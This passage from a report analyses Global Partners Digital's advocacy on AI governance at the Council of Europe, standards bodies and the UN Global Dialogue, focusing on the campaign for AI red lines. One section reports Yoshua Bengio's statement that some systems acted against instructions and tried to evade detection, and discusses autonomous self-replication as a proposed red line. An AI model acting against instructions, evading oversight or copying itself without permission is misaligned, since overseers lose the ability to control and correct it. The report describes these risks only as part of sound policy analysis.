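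CAI also produced a risk assessment method called HUDERIA, short for the Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment, which came out in November 2024. The Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Users examine how an AI system could affect people's rights and democratic institutions, record the risks and plan how to reduce them. Countries can use it even if they have not signed the treaty. In June 2025, a training course on the method drew 100 participants from 30 countries.

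HUDERIA is voluntary. GPD complained about this before HUDERIA appeared, because governments that assess risks in different ways may reach different conclusions about the same system. For example, a police force's face recognition system could be acceptable under one country's method and unacceptable under another's. The treaty requires governments to assess risks, as GPD wanted, but does not require them to use a particular method. GPD had a seat on the committee responsible for HUDERIA, but that alone does not show that GPD shaped the method.

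### The OECD: influence from elsewhere

GPD's record at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, is much thinner. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They are voluntary, but the EU, all OECD members and ten other countries have endorsed them.

In its 2021 application to CAHAI, GPD said it was working on AI rules at UNESCO, the EU, the UN Human Rights Council and General Assembly, and the International Telecommunication Union. It did not list the OECD, or mention any comments on the AI Principles or a seat on the OECD's civil-society advisory group. There is evidence only that GPD analysed the OECD's work from outside.

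That may have been a missed opportunity, because the Council of Europe took its definition of AI from the OECD. In 2021 GPD had preferred a definition based on automated decision-making, since it thought the alternatives in the survey were too vague or too narrow. Companies in the treaty talks wanted the OECD's version, and governments adopted it. The OECD's definition covers systems that generate "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". It was probably the better choice, because GPD's option could have left doubt about whether the treaty covered a chatbot that writes persuasive political messages but makes no decision about anyone.

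### Why technical standards matter

The treaty's principles are broad, so more detailed rules, including technical standards, will have to define much of what they mean in practice. A technical standard is an agreed specification for making, testing or managing a product. Most are voluntary, but laws and government contracts often rely on them. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

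The people who write a standard can therefore affect rights without discussing them. Suppose a standard for face recognition requires only one overall error rate. A system that works well for most people but often misidentifies Black women could pass. If the standard requires separate error rates for different groups, a buyer can see the problem before the police start using the system.

Four international bodies do much of this work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. National standards bodies send experts to it and cast the votes, so a campaigner usually has to join a national committee to take part. Governments have the main say in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, while companies and other organisations can generally take part as paying members. The IEEE,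 a professional association of engineers, is easier for individuals to join.

Small organisations find it hard to take part in standards work even when it is open to them. A standard can take years to write, and following the discussion requires engineering knowledge that few human rights lawyers have. There are also membership fees and travel to pay for. A large company can justify paying an engineer to attend because the standard may affect its products, but GPD would have to give up a good deal of other work to do the same.

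On technical standards, GPD has mostly argued about how standards bodies should treat human rights. It held sessions on standards at the Internet Governance Forum in 2023 and 2025, but the forum does not adopt technical standards. The FOC issued a joint statement on standards in 2024. GPD houses the coalition's Support Unit and has said it "facilitated" an earlier FOC statement on AI, so it probably helped with this one too. But the statement records the position of governments, and helping with it would not amount to taking part in a standards committee.

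Its work at the ITU comes closest to direct participation. In 2021 GPD said it was engaging there on AI and helping partner organisations coordinate, but it did not name any technical group it had joined or any standard it had tried to change. Persuading standards bodies to admit more civil-society experts could eventually do more good than sending one person to one committee. In the meantime, current committee members decide questions such as whether a face recognition test needs one error rate or several.

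## The United Nations and joint work with other civil-society groups

At the United Nations, GPD has to persuade far more governments than it dealt with at the Council of Europe, where a few dozen negotiated a binding treaty. The UN's new meetings on AI cannot bind any government. GPD does most of its UN work jointly with other civil-society groups.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the Global Dialogue

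UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. They promised in it to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy discussion, both of which HLAB-AI recommended the same month. The General Assembly set up the panel and the discussion by consensus on 26 August 2025, in Resolution 79/325.

The Scientific Panel consists of 40 independent experts who assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year. Its role is scientific, not regulatory, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN information centre briefing. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss the Panel's findings and their own policies with companies, civil society and researchers. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, though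 attendance estimates range from about 2,200 to more than 4,200 people. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the absence of the United States as an important political signal, given the country's influence over the AI industry.

Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, classifies UN processes by what they produce and how easily civil society can take part. The Dialogue produces discussion rather than binding rules or agreed norms. GPD rates it "partly open", the middle of three grades, meaning civil society faces "medium barriers". The guide does not define "medium", but its advice gives some idea of the barriers. Groups must check the registration rules for each session, and those that cannot travel must rely on written submissions.

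The two ambassadors who chair each Dialogue write a summary of it. Governments do not negotiate the text, which GPD says reduces its political weight. Campaigners can quote a negotiated document back to the governments that share responsibility for it, but a government that dislikes a sentence in the co-chairs' summary can reply that it never agreed to it. The summary is still of some use to campaigners because it feeds into the UN's 2027 review of the Compact.

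### What GPD wanted the new bodies to look like

In February 2025, GPD and ECNL responded to the UN's consultation on the two bodies with *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*. They asked for a panel of 50 to 100 people, chosen after a public call for applications and including members appointed by civil society. The Panel ended up smaller. The two groups also wanted the Dialogue to meet within or alongside the Internet Governance Forum and adopt its open methods. The UN made it a separate event, although the first session took place in the same week as the annual WSIS Forum.

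GPD and the other groups also wanted the UN to exclude industry-funded groups from the "civil society" category, including any organisation whose strategic objectives are influenced by corporate funding. This demand was awkward for GPD, which has taken money from Google and Meta. GPD would presumably reply that the money does not affect its objectives, but it does not publish the amounts, so the UN would have had difficulty determining whether the exclusion applied to it.

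### How the joint work is divided

The clearest example of joint advocacy is a submission to the Dialogue in April 2026. GPD made it with Fundación Karisma in Colombia, InternetLab in Brazil, R3D in Mexico, Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and the Media Foundation for West Africa in Ghana. Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026) lists all six as contributors but does not identify who drafted it. This is normal for joint papers, but it makes it hard to tell whether an organisation wrote much of the text or only approved it.

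Readers can sometimes infer from a joint paper's content who contributed what. GPD and ECNL based their 2025 submission on the study of international institutions they had published the year before, so they evidently did the research themselves. A later coalition paper discusses technical standards for proving where a video came from. WITNESS, a member that helps people document abuses on film, probably contributed that passage.

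GPD contributes knowledge of the UN's procedures. Its *AI policy hub* brings together its guides, its research and a calendar of UN meetings on AI. GPD also runs discussions. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it presented its map of international initiatives and led a roundtable on accountability, according to its *Reflections from MAP-AI* (2026). Both sessions were part of MAP-AI, a project led by the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre to widen participation in AI policy. Canada's grant is meant to support such work, but GPD's 2026 articles about the Dialogue do not mention subgrants or training for its partners.

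GPD's partners know how police forces, welfare offices and companies use AI in their own countries, and they have better access to their governments than GPD does. For example, Paradigm Initiative can approach Nigerian diplomats as a Nigerian organisation and ask them to raise a point in Geneva, which GPD cannot do from London.

### The Global Digital Rights Coalition and the Global Digital Justice Forum

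The Global Digital Rights Coalition (GDRC) began as an alliance for WSIS+20, the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society. In a June 2025 statement to the review, Global Partners Digital (2025) drew on the coalition's priorities and asked for human rights due diligence on new technologies, a permanent Internet Governance Forum, and a plan to carry out the Global Digital Compact through existing WSIS bodies instead of new ones. It also promoted a five-point plan for an inclusive review, published by 191 organisations and experts. A follow-up paper included a request for a stakeholder liaison. The review did get something similar, an informal sounding board of non-governmental participants.

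In early 2026 the coalition widened its work to the UN's AI bodies. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) lists 25 members, including GPD, ECNL, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Data Privacy Brasil, Research ICT Africa and Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. GPD hosts the coalition's web page, so it probably helps coordinate the group, but neither the coalition's submission nor GPD's 2025 statement describes GPD as the coalition's secretariat or leader.

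The Global Digital Justice Forum is a separate alliance that focuses more on economic power. In 2025 GPD joined four of its members to answer a UN survey on the Panel and the Dialogue. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey* describes AI as tied to labour, economic models and geopolitical interests, and lists GPD as a member of the forum. Two of the other authors, the Association for Progressive Communications and Derechos Digitales, also belong to the GDRC.

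### Following the demand for red lines

GPD has asked for red lines in its UN work on AI since at least February 2025, when it and ECNL called for the Dialogue to identify AI systems that governments should prohibit. Their examples included predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, and social scoring, which rewards or penalises people for their general behaviour.

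The idea became more prominent after the India summit. In *The AI Governance Void* (2026), GPD complained that the summit's host government had been too close to the companies whose investment it wanted, and that the programme was too broad for anyone to build a coalition. GPD urged civil-society groups to concentrate on what they could achieve within two years, and mentioned red lines, transparency guidelines and common systems for reporting AI incidents.

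GPD's main example was a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a national security risk. GPD argued that good governance would allow companies to refuse unsafe uses.

In April, GPD and its five partners made red lines one of three priorities, along with human oversight and due diligence. In May, the GDRC advised the Dialogue to issue recommendations on prohibited practices. GPD's *Drawing the Line* (3 July 2026) asked governments to commit to red lines and fund monitoring, and asked the co-chairs to include the red lines in the official outcome. It also asked the Panel to gather evidence on high-risk capabilities and uses, and companies to build the red lines into their products.

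António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named red lines as one of four priorities in his speech to the Dialogue, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. ICNL, a legal group in the GDRC, told the Dialogue that banning AI uses with unacceptable risks to human rights was "not a radical proposition". GPD had said nearly the same a few days earlier. Five coalitions, including the GDRC and the Global Digital Justice Forum, then used a very similar definition of red lines in their joint account of the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The groups had clearly agreed on a message, but not on a list of uses to ban.

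| Paper | AI systems or uses it names for prohibition |
|---|---|
| ECNL and Global Partners Digital, February 2025 | Facial and emotion recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, social scoring |
| Global Digital Rights Coalition, May 2026 | None by name |
| Global Partners Digital, 3 July 2026 | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people |
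| Five coalitions, 31 July 2026 | Biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, targeting without meaningful human control, AI that adds to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw participants converging: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build their capacity; gaps in computing power and skills need investment; human rights matter throughout AI's life cycle, especially the protection of children; and no government or company can govern AI alone. GPD and its allies got human rights onto the list, but the list includes no red lines, and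 its wording on human rights does not commit anyone to banning anything.

The Panel does not make rules, so it could not have adopted red lines. It could supply evidence for them, and campaigners have already used its July 2026 preliminary report this way. The five coalitions cited the Panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm their AI products cause.

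GPD promised to follow the Dialogue with a policy brief on how to define, implement and enforce red lines under existing human rights law. The brief was supposed to answer the hardest questions about GPD's proposal, but GPD does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

### Does existing law already contain the red lines?

GPD says red lines would create no new obligations. Under existing law, restrictions on rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. GPD argues that the harm some AI systems do is inherent in their purpose, so no safeguard could make them pass this test. In its view, existing law therefore already forbids these systems, and governments only need to say so explicitly.

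This argument is politically useful because governments that have joined human rights treaties cannot easily dismiss the demand as a new burden, and campaigners do not have to wait for another treaty. Campaigners can also point to General Assembly Resolution 78/265 of 2024, which called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But the resolution is not binding and does not specify which systems it covers.

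The legal argument is weaker because courts apply the tests of necessity and proportionality case by case, while a red line applies whatever the circumstances. If the police wanted to scan faces at a railway station for two hours to find a kidnapped child, a court would ask whether a law authorised the scan, whether a less intrusive method would work, and what would happen to everyone else's images. It might well allow the scan, but a complete ban on live face recognition would prohibit it.

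GPD could answer that two hours at one station is not mass surveillance. Someone would then have to decide where mass surveillance begins, and human rights treaties do not specify a number of cameras or hours. The EU faced this problem in its AI Act, which bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding abducted people and preventing terrorist attacks. Governments that claim necessity will ask for similar exceptions elsewhere.

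There is still a good case for a strict ban, because people rarely know that a camera has identified them, so few can challenge it in court, and equipment bought for an emergency tends to stay in use. These reasons support making a new rule, but they don't show that the rule already exists. GPD has a stronger argument against AI built to manipulate people's beliefs, because human rights law protects freedom of thought absolutely and states cannot justify interfering with it as necessary. Regulators would still have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising.

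GPD also overstates the reach of human rights law when it describes it as "binding both states and companies". Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, so a red line for companies would need new legislation in many countries.

Governments would be largely responsible for defining and enforcing the red lines, and some of them use the systems GPD wants to ban. GPD asks governments to help define the scope of the red lines and to invest in monitoring. In 2025 GPD and ECNL also suggested using the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records. The review can embarrass a government but cannot force it to stop using such systems. Aneja and Gupta, who also want enforceable red lines, point out that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments.

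Many governments may not accept human rights as the starting point. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. The scholars thought wider access to AI was a more promising basis for agreement.

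### Weapons and AI that copies itself

Most of GPD's red lines concern things that governments or companies deliberately do to people. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also addresses weapons and autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human permission. The call launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

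GPD's approach does not deal well with autonomous replication. It focuses on harm inherent in a system's purpose, but a general-purpose model could become able to copy itself without anyone intending it. Regulators would need to test for this ability before release and decide how much of it to allow. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) allows for this by applying red lines to behaviours and capabilities as well as uses, and by relying on incident reports to refine and enforce them. A state's duty to protect life gives it a reason to set such a limit, but human rights law does not specify what it should be.

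The five coalitions moved closer to the Global Call by adding lethal force and weapons of mass destruction to their list. They did not add autonomous replication, although the danger of losing control of AI was by then prominent at the UN. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

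At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments could agree on this much more easily than on GPD's red lines, because nearly all of them have already renounced biological weapons, while many use mass surveillance or predictive policing. GPD's red lines, however, address harms that are already happening.

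Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for red lines and independent verification of AI safety. According to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), he asked the governments that host AI companies and the governments in those companies' supply chains to agree on common limits. His support gives GPD a powerful ally, though he cannot force those governments to act.

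### What GPD gains and loses by working in coalitions

Joint papers can become vague or cover too many topics. Two organisations named specific systems to ban in February 2025, but the GDRC's 25 members named none in May 2026. Their submission also covered gender equality, data governance, working conditions, the environment and the authenticity of videos, although GPD had urged campaigners two months earlier to concentrate on a few achievable goals. Larger alliances do not always produce weaker texts. In July, the five coalitions named more prohibited uses than GPD had, though they left out predictive policing, which GPD had wanted banned.

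Some organisations also take part in more than one of the five coalitions, so a diplomat who reads a statement from all five hears from those organisations more than once. GPD, the Association for Progressive Communications and Derechos Digitales have worked in both the GDRC and the Global Digital Justice Forum. The two organisations that lead MAP-AI, another of the five, belong to the GDRC as well.

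Civil-society groups also have unequal resources. An organisation with paid policy staff can follow every consultation and is more likely to write the first draft, while a smaller one may struggle to get a visa for Geneva. The GDRC asked for travel money, online access and meetings that suit different time zones. GPD's free guides and calendar help a little, but they do not fund the time people spend taking part.

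In return, the groups share work that none could easily do alone, and they gain access. On 8 July the GDRC ran a session on red lines at the UN's Geneva headquarters with the Global Digital Justice Forum and the UN human rights office. The session was part of a day-long event with 180 participants, 19 of them from governments, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The Dialogue's co-chairs spoke at another session that day. Civil society submitted more written contributions to the Dialogue than any other non-governmental group, according to Aneja and Gupta, and more than half of all written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

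The GDRC had asked the UN to reserve at least half the speaking time for non-governmental participants, but after the meeting the five coalitions complained that they had had limited opportunities to engage directly with governments. The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation expects the co-chairs to work towards common understandings on the main issues. That would give GPD's coalitions a better chance of getting red lines into a text that governments have helped to shape.
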